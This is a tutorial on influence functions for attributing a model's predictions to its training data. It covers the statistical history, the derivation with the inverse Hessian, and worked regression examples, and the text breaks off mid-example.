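# Influence functions: estimating how reweighting training examples changes a model's behaviour

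## The question influence functions answer and where they came from

In machine learning, an influence function is a derivative that measures how fast a trained model's behaviour changes as the weight of one training example changes. Researchers use it to trace a prediction back to the training data by asking how the prediction would differ if a particular example had counted for less or been absent. For example, a spam filter may throw away a genuine invoice because someone mislabelled a few of its training emails, and an engineer would like to know which ones.

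Many methods for explaining a prediction treat the model as fixed. They change the input and observe the output, or they fit a simpler model that approximates it near the input. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) looked instead at where the model itself came from, since its parameters ultimately come from its training data.

Leave-one-out retraining answers the question directly by deleting the example, training again, and comparing the new model with the old one. Each run covers only one example, so ranking all $n$ examples in a training set takes $n$ further runs, though the retrained models can then be used for any number of predictions. One of the data sets Koh and Liang used has 55,000 images of handwritten digits. At a minute per run, leaving out each image in turn would take about 38 days, and for a model that takes weeks to train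 once, the method is impractical. An influence function replaces these runs with a calculation on the model already trained.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a restaurant has records of 100 deliveries that took 30 minutes on average, and wants to predict how long the next one will take. The simplest model predicts the same number of minutes, $\theta$, for every delivery. That number is the model's only parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them.

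A loss scores one prediction against what happened, with larger scores for worse predictions. A common choice is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is the actual time; a prediction of 35 minutes for a delivery that took 29 has a loss of 18. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta),$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th example and $L$ is the loss. Training tries to make this average as small as possible. For the restaurant the best $\theta$ is simply the mean, 30.

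The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At $\theta=35$ the slope of the restaurant's risk is 5. The risk therefore rises at a rate of 5 per extra minute predicted, and a training algorithm would lower $\theta$. At $\theta=30$ the slope is zero, as it must be at the minimum.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes, and the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives that records it for every pair of parameters. To see why a matrix is necessary, give the model a second parameter, the extra minutes to add when it rains, and let four of the 100 deliveries fall on rainy days. The Hessian is then

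$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.04\\ 0.04 & 0.04\end{pmatrix},$$

with the basic time first and the rain supplement second. The curvature for the supplement is only 0.04, because 96 of the 100 predictions do not depend on it. The data pin that parameter down loosely, and a single rainy delivery can move it a long way.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The restaurant's risk is convex and curves upwards in every direction, so it is shaped like a bowl, with exactly one lowest point. The risk of a neural network is generally not convex. Swapping two of the network's internal units, together with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so one minimum usually implies another somewhere else, often with worse parameter settings in between. This matters to the counterfactual because "the model trained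 without this example" refers to one definite model only if training can end at only one set of parameters.

The remaining terms concern the change itself. An example weight is the factor by which one example's loss counts in the training objective. In the empirical risk every example has weight $1/n$, here 0.01, and removing an example takes its weight to zero. Suppose one delivery took 50 minutes, and add a small amount $\epsilon$ to its weight. The best prediction becomes

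$$\theta(\epsilon)=\frac{30+50\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},$$

whose derivative at $\epsilon=0$ is 20. That derivative is the influence of the slow delivery on the parameter. Removal corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/100$, so the influence predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 0.200 if the restaurant strikes the delivery from its records. The mean of the other 99 is in fact lower by 0.202.

We usually care less about the parameter than about something the model does, and any differentiable quantity measured on the trained model can serve as the downstream objective. The most common choice is the loss on a test example, and that example is called the query. Suppose the query is a new delivery that took 29 minutes, for which the model's loss is 0.5. The loss has slope 1 at $\theta=30$, so the influence of the 50-minute delivery on it is again 20 ($1 \times 20$). The predicted effect of removing that delivery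 is to lower the loss by 0.20, while the true drop is 0.18. The two differ because the estimate is linear and the real loss is curved, but the gap is small because removing one of 100 examples moves the parameter only slightly.

The sign of an influence often causes confusion in this literature. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving a training example more weight. An example is therefore harmful if its influence on the query's loss is positive and helpful if it is negative, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. The predicted effect of removing the example is $-1/n$ times its influence, so it has the opposite sign.

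### Forty years of small data sets

Statisticians were leaving out observations one at a time long before deep learning, though at first for purposes other than measuring each observation's influence. The jackknife is a general method for estimating how uncertain an estimate is. It omits one observation, recomputes the estimate, repeats this for every observation, and calculates a variance from the spread of the results. A related calculation corrects for bias, the tendency of an estimate to be too high or too low on average.

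Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum written at Bell Laboratories, began from the remark that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel proposed to give the observation only slightly less weight than the others, and to consider the limit as the deficiency shrinks to nothing. If $\epsilon$ now stands for the weight taken away from observation $i$, the estimate changes by

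$$\hat\theta_{(i)}(\epsilon)-\hat\theta=-\epsilon D_i+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}D_{ii}-\cdots,$$

where $D_i$ and $D_{ii}$ are the first and second derivatives of the estimate with respect to that weight. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ gives back the ordinary jackknife. The first derivative is what machine learning now calls influence, and for the restaurant's mean it is just the distance of a delivery from 30 minutes. Jaeckel's variance estimate is the sum of the squared $D_i$ divided by $n^2$, and the bias estimate uses the second derivatives in a similar way.

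Jaeckel works through the memorandum's cases by algebra, without data. One is the sample variance with $n$ in the denominator, which is slightly too low on average. Once he adjusts a constant (he calls this a "fudge"), the infinitesimal correction replaces $n$ by $n-1$, which removes the bias exactly. A case that mattered more for later work covers the many estimates, including maximum likelihood, that solve an equation summing one term per observation. For these, the derivative is minus the observation's own term divided by the average slope of all the terms, which is the formula of modern influence functions for a model with one parameter. Jaeckel also proved that, for sufficiently smooth estimates, the ordinary and infinitesimal jackknives converge to the same variance as the sample grows. He thought the choice between them would probably depend on which was easier to compute, and for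 neural networks this decides it.

The same derivative had already appeared in Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, as Jaeckel acknowledges. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used it to study robustness, the ability of an estimator to withstand bad data. The influence curve gives the rate at which an estimate changes when a little probability is added at a point $x$, for every possible $x$, observed or not. It describes an estimator under an assumed distribution, so it involves no sample size. For the mean, the curve is an unbounded straight line. If the mean is 30 minutes and a clerk types 500 instead of 50, the influence of that entry rises from 20 to 470. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, has a curve that levels off. Hampel compared estimators, including trimmed means and the maximum likelihood family, by their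 robustness near standard statistical models.

Neither of them was chiefly trying to find out which records in a particular data set deserved a second look. That was the problem of Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of measured variables, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. Cook measured how far those weights move when the analyst deletes one observation, using as a yardstick the confidence region, the set of parameter values that the full data leave plausible at a stated level. On the face of it the measure requires $n+1$ regressions. Cook showed that one is enough, because

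$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}.$$

This $D_i$, now known as Cook's distance, is a different quantity from Jaeckel's derivative. Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $t_i$ is the observation's prediction error divided by its standard error, and $v_i$ is the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly its own outcome affects the model's prediction for it.

The result is exact for the full deletion of an observation, whereas Jaeckel's derivative describes an infinitesimal loss of weight. The two differ by the factor $1-v_i$. In the restaurant's one-parameter model, every delivery has leverage 0.01, so dividing the predicted fall of 0.200 by 0.99 gives the true fall of 0.202.

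The formula also shows why a large error is a poor guide to influence. In one of Cook's illustrations, an observation with a standardised error of only 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has the same impact on the regression as one with an error of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. Cook found the same pattern in a well-known data set of sixteen observations, which relates total employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest standardised error but little influence. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, and deleting it would move the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region. In a second data set, with 13 observations and four explanatory variables, deleting the most influential observation moved the estimate only to the edge of the 10% region.

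Cook came very close to the modern question in the 1977 paper when he adapted the measure to a single prediction, comparing what the regression predicts for a chosen input with and without a given observation. On Cook's scale, which allows for the uncertainty of each prediction, deleting an observation changes the prediction at that observation's own input at least as much as any other. If that change is negligible, an analyst doesn't need to check the other predictions.

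Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, then built their diagnostics on a version of the influence curve computed from the observed sample. These diagnostics covered groups of cases as well as single ones. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida and had 24 observations and 10 parameters, according to Koh and Liang. Refitting a regression 24 times takes little computation, so saving computer time is unlikely to have been the main aim. Cook and Weisberg were concerned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the relationships the analyst is trying to study. They collected this work in a 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, which Koh and Liang cite for the result on upweighting an example.

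Some researchers, including Cook, one of the founders, were not satisfied with the theoretical basis. Cook (1986) accepted that the influence curve had been valuable in designing robust estimators. But the curve depends on choosing a suitable functional of the true underlying distribution, and Cook thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics based on changing case weights. The machine-learning version largely avoids this difficulty because it differentiates the outcome of training on the actual training data and doesn't need a true distribution.

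### What changed in 2017

Before Koh and Liang's work, machine learning researchers had made only scattered use of influence functions, for instance to study the robustness of kernel methods and to speed up their cross-validation. Two obstacles hindered larger applications, and the first was the amount of computation. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. It has about 61 million entries for a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and a trillion for a network with a million. Koh and Liang borrowed techniques from numerical optimisation that avoid forming the matrix explicitly. These techniques need only gradients and the product of the Hessian with a given vector, both of which standard software can compute automatically.

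The other obstacle was that the theory assumes a smooth and strictly convex risk and a model that sits exactly at its minimum. Deep networks commonly violate all of these assumptions. Koh and Liang claimed that the estimates remain useful even so, and supported this with retraining experiments on a small convolutional network (a type of neural network for images) that had not finished converging and on a classifier whose loss has a kink.

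Neither the question nor the derivative was new, but the computational method made it possible to study the question in much larger models. Others soon used the same way of avoiding refitting for other purposes. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) returned to Jaeckel's idea to approximate cross-validation and the bootstrap, which both assess a model by repeatedly refitting it under different data weights. No theorem showed that influence estimates remain accurate for deep networks in general when their assumptions fail, so only comparison with retraining could support that claim. Reviewing the field eight years after the claim was made, Zhu and Cangelosi still listed non-convex deep networks as an open challenge and cited studies from 2020 and 2022 in which the estimates disagreed with exact leave-one-out retraining.

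## How reweighting one example changes the trained model and its test loss

For the restaurant's one-number model, a short formula gives the best prediction at any example weight, and it is easy to differentiate. Most models have no such formula, and even logistic regression, a standard classification method, needs an iterative algorithm to find its parameters. The derivative still exists, and it follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at a smooth minimum.

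### From the weight to the parameters

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the empirical risk $R$. Add $\epsilon$ times the loss of one example $z$ to the risk, and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}.$$

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, call this the response function. As $\epsilon$ varies, it traces a path through parameter space that passes through $\hat\theta$ at $\epsilon=0$. At $\epsilon=1/n$ the example counts twice. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ its loss cancels out, leaving the total loss of the other $n-1$ examples divided by $n$. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ does not move the minimum, so this point is exactly the leave-one-out model.

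Any further reduction would give the example a negative weight, and training would then favour a higher loss on it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the training objective may then not be strongly convex, even if every example's loss is. A strongly convex function curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, so it has a single minimum.

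Since $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ is a minimum for each $\epsilon$, the gradient of the new objective with respect to the parameters is zero all along the path:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

We usually cannot solve this equation for $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$, but the implicit function theorem gives conditions under which it still defines a smooth path. We start from a known solution, here $\hat\theta$ at $\epsilon=0$. If the left-hand side is continuously differentiable and its matrix of derivatives with respect to $\theta$ is invertible at that solution, then exactly one smooth path of solutions passes through it for small $\epsilon$. This matrix is the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, so a twice continuously differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian are enough.

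Now differentiate the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, which appears both inside the parameters and as the factor in front of the example's gradient. The chain and product rules give

$$\left[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the example's own curvature drops out of the bracket and only $H$ is left. Solving for the derivative gives

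$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction that increases the loss on $z$ fastest. Because of the minus sign, extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters to lower that loss, and the inverse Hessian makes the movement larger in directions where the risk is flatter. In the restaurant example, the Hessian is 1 and the 50-minute delivery has gradient $-20$, so the formula gives 20, as before.

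Koh and Liang reach the same result by a less formal route, which their appendix describes as "not fully rigorous". They expand the zero-gradient condition around $\hat\theta$, drop the higher-order terms and solve for the displacement. Write $\Delta$ for that displacement, $\hat\theta(\epsilon)-\hat\theta$. Before the last simplification it is the solution of

$$\left(H+\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right)\Delta=-\nabla R(\hat\theta)-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

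This $\Delta$ is one step of Newton's method, which approximates a function by the quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point and moves to that quadratic's minimum. The step reduces to the influence formula when $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero and $\epsilon$ is so small that the example's own curvature hardly matters.

### From the parameters to the test loss

The last step turns this change in the parameters into a change in the downstream objective, $f(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

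$$\mathcal I_f(z)=\left.\frac{d f(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

With $p$ parameters, each gradient is a list of $p$ numbers and the inverse Hessian is a $p\times p$ matrix, so the product is a single number. If $f$ is the loss on a query, $\nabla f$ is the query's gradient. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for any differentiable $f$, which could also be the probability of an answer or the average loss over a test set. The formula does not cover accuracy, because accuracy stays constant until a prediction flips and then jumps.

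Removal corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted effect of deleting $z$ is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx-\frac1n\,\mathcal I_f(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is the leave-one-out model. Adding a second copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=+1/n$, and the prediction is the same number with the opposite sign. Grosse and colleagues can therefore present their method as an estimate of what adding a sequence to the training data would do, although most of the literature speaks of removal.

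Some papers leave out the minus sign. Bae and colleagues differentiate with respect to the weight removed from an example, so their formula for the parameters has no minus sign. The score of Sindlinger and colleagues also has no minus sign, so a positive score means the example helps the model on the query. Their score also omits the factor $1/n$.

Every term in the formula comes from the training data and one finished model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula doesn't require saved parameters from earlier in training. However, it gives the same answer whether the model was trained on an example at the beginning of training or at the end.

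### A regression with three points

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. For example, we can fit the line $y=\theta x$ to the points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$, with half the squared residual as the loss. The first two points fit exactly when $\theta=1$ and the third when $\theta=2$, so the fitted slope is between 1 and 2.

The gradient of the loss at a point is $-x(y-\theta x)$. Setting the sum of the three gradients to zero gives

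$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{1+4+18}{1+4+9}=\frac{23}{14}\approx1.643.$$

At this slope the gradients are 0.643, 2.571 and $-3.214$, which sum to zero. The second derivative of each loss is $x^2$, and the Hessian is their average, $14/3$.

Now take out $(1,1)$. The line passes above this point, which therefore pulls the slope down, and deleting it should let the slope rise. Its gradient is exactly $9/14$, so its influence on the parameter is

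$$-\frac{3}{14}\cdot\frac{9}{14}=-\frac{27}{196}\approx-0.1378.$$

Multiplying by $-1/3$ gives a predicted change in slope of $9/196$, or $+0.0459$. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of $22/13\approx1.692$, an actual rise of $9/182$, or $+0.0495$. The estimate has the right sign but is about 7% too small.

The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the full risk, $14/3$, which includes a contribution of $1/3$ from $(1,1)$. Removing that point lowers the curvature to $13/3$, so the slope moves further than predicted. Using $13/3$ in the formula gives the exact change in slope, $9/182$, because one Newton step always reaches the minimum of a quadratic. The ratio of the two curvatures, $13/14$, is one minus the leverage of $(1,1)$, which is the same factor that separates Jaeckel's derivative from Cook's full deletion.

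By contrast, the influence estimate overestimates the effect of duplicating the point. A second copy of $(1,1)$ lowers the slope to $24/15=1.6$, a change of $-0.0429$, whereas the estimate is $-0.0459$. Because the estimate is linear in the point's weight, it predicts changes of equal size for removal and duplication, and here that size lies between the two true ones.

The query is the test point $(2,4)$. The fitted line predicts 3.286 at this point, which is 0.714 too low, so the loss is 0.2551 and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $-2\times0.714=-1.429$. The influence of $(1,1)$ on this loss is $(-1.429)\times(-0.1378)=0.1968$, which is positive, so the training point is harmful to the query. The predicted change in loss from removing it is $-0.0656$. After refitting without it, the line predicts 3.385 and the loss is 0.1893, an actual change of $-0.0658$.

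The predicted change in the loss is thus right to within a quarter of one per cent, although the predicted change in the parameter was off by 7%. This is less impressive than it looks, because two errors happen to cancel:

- The estimate moves the parameter too little. Had it used the true change of 0.0495, the straight-line prediction for the loss would have been $-0.0706$, so this error makes the predicted fall too small by 0.0050.
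- The test loss is a curve, not a straight line. It flattens as the slope approaches 2, where the line would pass through the test point, and so it falls by less than its initial slope implies. The difference is $\tfrac12\times4\times0.0495^2=0.0049$, and ignoring it makes the predicted fall too large.

The errors can add up for a different test point, such as $(2,3)$. The line already passes above this point, so the loss rises at an increasing rate as the slope gets steeper. The predicted change in loss is $+0.0262$ and the actual change is $+0.0331$, so the estimate misses about a fifth of the effect. The training point $(1,1)$ is also an easier case than the outlying point $(3,6)$, whose removal shifts the slope far more than its influence predicts. Close agreement on one pair of examples is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate in general.

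### Several weights at once, and changes to an example

Nothing in the derivation requires that only one weight should change. If each example $z_i$ has its weight changed by $\epsilon_i$, the same steps give

$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),\qquad \Delta f\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\mathcal I_f(z_i).$$

The first-order effects of reweighting several examples add up. Giordano and colleagues state the result for arbitrary weights, which covers leaving out any $k$ examples as well as the bootstrap, where a random draw may include one example three times and another not at all. The approximation uses the same Hessian for every choice of weights, so once the Hessian is inverted or factorised, each new set of weights takes about as much computation as one matrix-vector multiplication.

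Raising all the weights by the same amount multiplies the whole risk by a constant, which cannot move its minimum. The formula gives the same result, because the gradients of all the examples sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, so their influences on any downstream objective also sum to zero. Influence is therefore relative, and if some training examples help on a query, others must hurt.

That conclusion depends on how one treats regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that many training objectives include. Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of each example's loss, so removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) keep the penalty at full strength whichever examples they remove, so the influences need not sum to zero. The two conventions describe slightly different retrained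 models.

Koh and colleagues add up the influences of individual examples to predict how removing a group of them changes a test prediction or test loss. This does not work for what they call self-loss, the model's loss on the removed examples themselves, because the loss being predicted depends on which examples are in the group. For two examples A and B, the self-loss includes the effect of removing A on the loss at B and of removing B on the loss at A. The self-losses of A and B taken separately include neither effect.

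When a model is actually retrained, the effect of removing several examples is not generally the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If ten training examples are nearly identical, removing any one of them may hardly matter, while removing all ten could change the model a great deal. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) starts from an estimate that partly accounts for this by using the Hessian of the remaining data, like the $13/3$ above. It substitutes the Hessian of the full data only when the removed fraction is small.

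The rule for several weights also tells us what happens when one example replaces another. To replace $z$ by $z'$, move weight $\epsilon$ from the old example to the new one:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\right].$$

Replacing an example completely moves its full weight of $1/n$ to the new example, so the predicted change in the parameters is $+1/n$ times this derivative. Koh and Liang's paper has $-1/n$ instead, which is a slip, since the formula they derive from it a few lines later has the correct sign.

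The method can replace one example with another however different they are, because it gradually shifts weight between them and needs no intermediate inputs. It therefore applies to text, where a word cannot be half changed, and to changes of label. In the three-point regression, suppose the first point should have been $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The gradient changes by $-1$, so the predicted change in the slope is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{3}{14}=\tfrac1{14}$, or about 0.0714. Refitting gives a slope of $24/14$, a rise of exactly $1/14$. The estimate has no error here because the curvature of a squared loss depends on $x$ but not on $y$, so correcting the label does not change the Hessian.

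When the input consists of continuous numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, we can also ask about a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ of a training example. The gradient of its loss then changes by about $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The matrix in brackets has one row for each parameter and one column for each input feature, and it records how the gradient responds to each feature. Substituting this into the replacement formula gives

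$$\Delta f\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\left[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\delta.$$

The expression multiplying $\delta$ is a vector with one number per input feature. If the example is a training image and $f$ is the loss on a query, the vector gives the change to each pixel that would raise the query's loss fastest. An attacker could use it to alter training images, and an engineer could use it to find which features of an example affect a prediction. Koh and Liang omit the factor $1/n$ when they define this quantity but include it when they explain how to compute it. Omitting it changes the size of the numbers but not their relative sizes or signs.

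The input formula involves one more approximation than the replacement formula, because it requires a small $\delta$ as well as a small weight. For the point $(1,1)$ the bracket is $2\hat\theta x-y=2.286$, so the slope should fall by 0.163 per unit increase in $x$, or by 0.0163 if the point moves to $(1.1,1)$. When the model is refitted with the moved point, the slope falls by 0.0172.

### What the derivation takes for granted

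The three-point regression was a favourable case. Its risk is quadratic, its Hessian is a single number, and its minimum is unique. The only difficulty for the theory was that removing one point removed a third of the data. For a neural network, any of the following premises can fail.

1. **The parameters minimise the risk.** The derivation begins from a gradient of zero, but engineers often stop training earlier, to save computation or to prevent overfitting. In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), which uses influence scores to help choose data for labelling, training stops according to the loss on held-out data, so the condition holds only approximately. Koh and Liang offer a partial defence. Close to a minimum, a Newton step taken after upweighting an example is roughly the sum of two parts: the step that the model would have taken anyway, which is the same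 for every example, and $\epsilon$ times the influence. The estimates can then still compare examples with one another, even though they leave out the effect of further training. The defence is harder to apply to a model trained on one data set and then on another, since the final parameters may be far from optimal for the earlier data.

2. **The Hessian is positive definite and the minimum is unique.** A positive definite Hessian means that the risk curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees that the inverse exists. This is a local condition. The implicit function theorem promises a single path near $\hat\theta$, but a network retrained from scratch may end at a different minimum, about which the derivative contains no information. A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit the data equally well in many ways. As Grosse and colleagues explain, the Hessian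 may then have no inverse and there is no unique response function to differentiate. Away from a minimum, the risk may even curve downwards in some directions.

3. **The change of weight is small enough for a straight-line estimate.** If the response function is twice differentiable, the error in the parameters is of order $\epsilon^2$, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write. Giordano and colleagues prove an explicit bound for the removal of a fixed number of examples. If no example's gradient grows without limit as the data set grows, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. The effect itself shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, so the estimate becomes relatively more accurate with more data. Their theorem assumes, however, that the inverse Hessian stays bounded over the whole range of allowed parameters, and the bound becomes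 looser as that inverse becomes larger. A large data set is therefore not sufficient on its own. The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the linear estimate can fail whenever retraining would move the parameters far, whatever the reason.

4. **The computed inverse is accurate.** The formula contains the exact inverse Hessian, which is out of reach for a large network. Researchers approximate it, or restrict it to part of the network, as *Soft Strategy Selection* does by keeping only the last layer. Sun and Valaee describe the result as a dilemma. An approximate inverse adds its own error to an estimate that is already approximate, while an exact calculation is practical only for fairly small models and can end up costing more than retraining. Their way out is to work with a matrix whose size depends on the number of training examples and outputs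 instead of the number of parameters. It applies only to models that behave throughout training almost like linear functions of their parameters.

5. **Training on the same data returns the same model.** The notation $\arg\min$ treats the trained model as a function of the data alone. Real training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. This makes no difference if the risk is strongly convex and training runs to the end, because every run arrives at the same minimum. In other cases a comparison of one run with the example and one without it mixes the effect of the example with the effect of chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the trained model is better thought of as a random draw, and that the quantity to predict is how the whole distribution of models shifts when the data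 change.

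## What the inverse Hessian contributes

The influence formula has three factors: the gradient for the query, the gradient for the training example, and the inverse Hessian, a large matrix between them. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters, since a model that gives one example more weight must still fit the rest. If the other examples did not matter, a dot product of the two gradients would be enough to rank the training examples.

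The restaurant's model with a rain supplement, where only four of the 100 deliveries were rainy, shows the effect. Suppose one dry delivery and one rainy delivery each took ten minutes longer than the model predicts. Their gradients are $(-10,0)$ and $(-10,-10)$, which do not differ greatly in length. According to the influence formula, removing the dry delivery lowers the basic time by 0.10 minutes and raises the supplement by the same amount. Removing the rainy one leaves the basic time unchanged and lowers the supplement by 2.5 minutes. (The true fall is 3.3 minutes. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and removing one of four rainy deliveries is not a small change.) The rainy delivery has more influence because only three other rainy deliveries constrain the supplement, whereas 95 other dry ones constrain the basic time. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of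 the other training points. An example has more influence if its gradient points in a direction where the parameters can move without increasing the loss on the rest of the data much.

### Influence as a sum over directions

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For the Hessian, the eigenvalue $\kappa_j$ is the curvature of the risk along the eigenvector $v_j$. Because the Hessian is symmetric, we can choose eigenvectors that have length one and are perpendicular to each other, with one for each parameter. Written in these directions, the influence becomes a sum:

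$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\left(v_j^{\top}\nabla f\right)\left(v_j^{\top}\nabla L\right)}{\kappa_j}.$$

Each term multiplies the query's slope along one direction by the training example's slope along the same direction, then divides by the curvature in that direction. A training example can therefore affect a query only through directions that affect both, and flatter shared directions count for more.

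If every curvature is positive, we can divide each component of both gradients by $\sqrt{\kappa_j}$ instead of dividing the product of the components by $\kappa_j$. Influence is then minus the dot product of the two rescaled gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly presents the formula as an inner product weighted by the inverse eigenvalues. The rescaling stretches the parameter space so that the bowl around the minimum is equally steep on all sides.

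The rescaling also makes influence independent of the units of the parameters. If the restaurant records its rain supplement in seconds instead of minutes, the gradient components for that parameter shrink by a factor of 60 and its curvature shrinks by a factor of 3,600. These changes cancel in the influence formula. A plain dot product of gradients has no curvature term to offset the smaller gradients, so changing units could change the ranking of the training examples even though the model's predictions stay the same.

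However, the directions with the most weight are also the hardest to measure. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that when a Hessian is estimated with random noise that favours no direction, the variance of the inverse-Hessian-vector product along an eigenvector is proportional to $1/\kappa_j^2$. Noise of the same size therefore produces 10,000 times as much variance in a direction with curvature 0.1 as in one with curvature 10. Trained neural networks have many flat directions. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), the vast majority of their Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few are slightly negative.

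### Gradient similarity and nearest neighbours

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves only the dot product of the two gradients, a method known as gradient similarity. It takes much less computation, but it can give a nonzero score to a training example that has no influence on the prediction. In the restaurant's model, the gradients of the dry and rainy deliveries above have a dot product of 100, yet removing a rainy delivery cannot change any prediction for dry weather, because only the supplement changes. With the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, the product is exactly zero.

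Nearest-neighbour methods are simpler still. They look for training inputs that resemble the query's input and ignore the model's parameters. Koh and Liang compared the two approaches using logistic regression with labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, where the influence of a training example on the query's loss is

$$-y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\,\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^{\top}x)\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x.$$

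Here $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and $\sigma(-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. For inputs of equal norm, a nearest-neighbour search uses only $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}x$, so it lacks both the inverse Hessian and the $\sigma$ factor, which gives badly fitted examples more influence.

Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a test image of a 7, they computed the influence of the training images with the full formula and with parts of it removed, to see what each part does. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful and every image of a 1 appeared harmful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the product $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}x$ cannot be negative and only the labels can change the sign of the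 influence. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful. Leaving out the training-loss factor made many examples with almost no influence look important. Without either part, the scores were far from those given by the full formula.

The paper reports similar trends for other test images. This experiment used the full influence formula as the reference, so it shows that the inverse Hessian changes the influence estimates a great deal. Checking whether it makes them more accurate requires retraining the model.

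How can an example with the right label do harm? Imagine images with just two pixels, which are usually bright together or dark together, and a Hessian of

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

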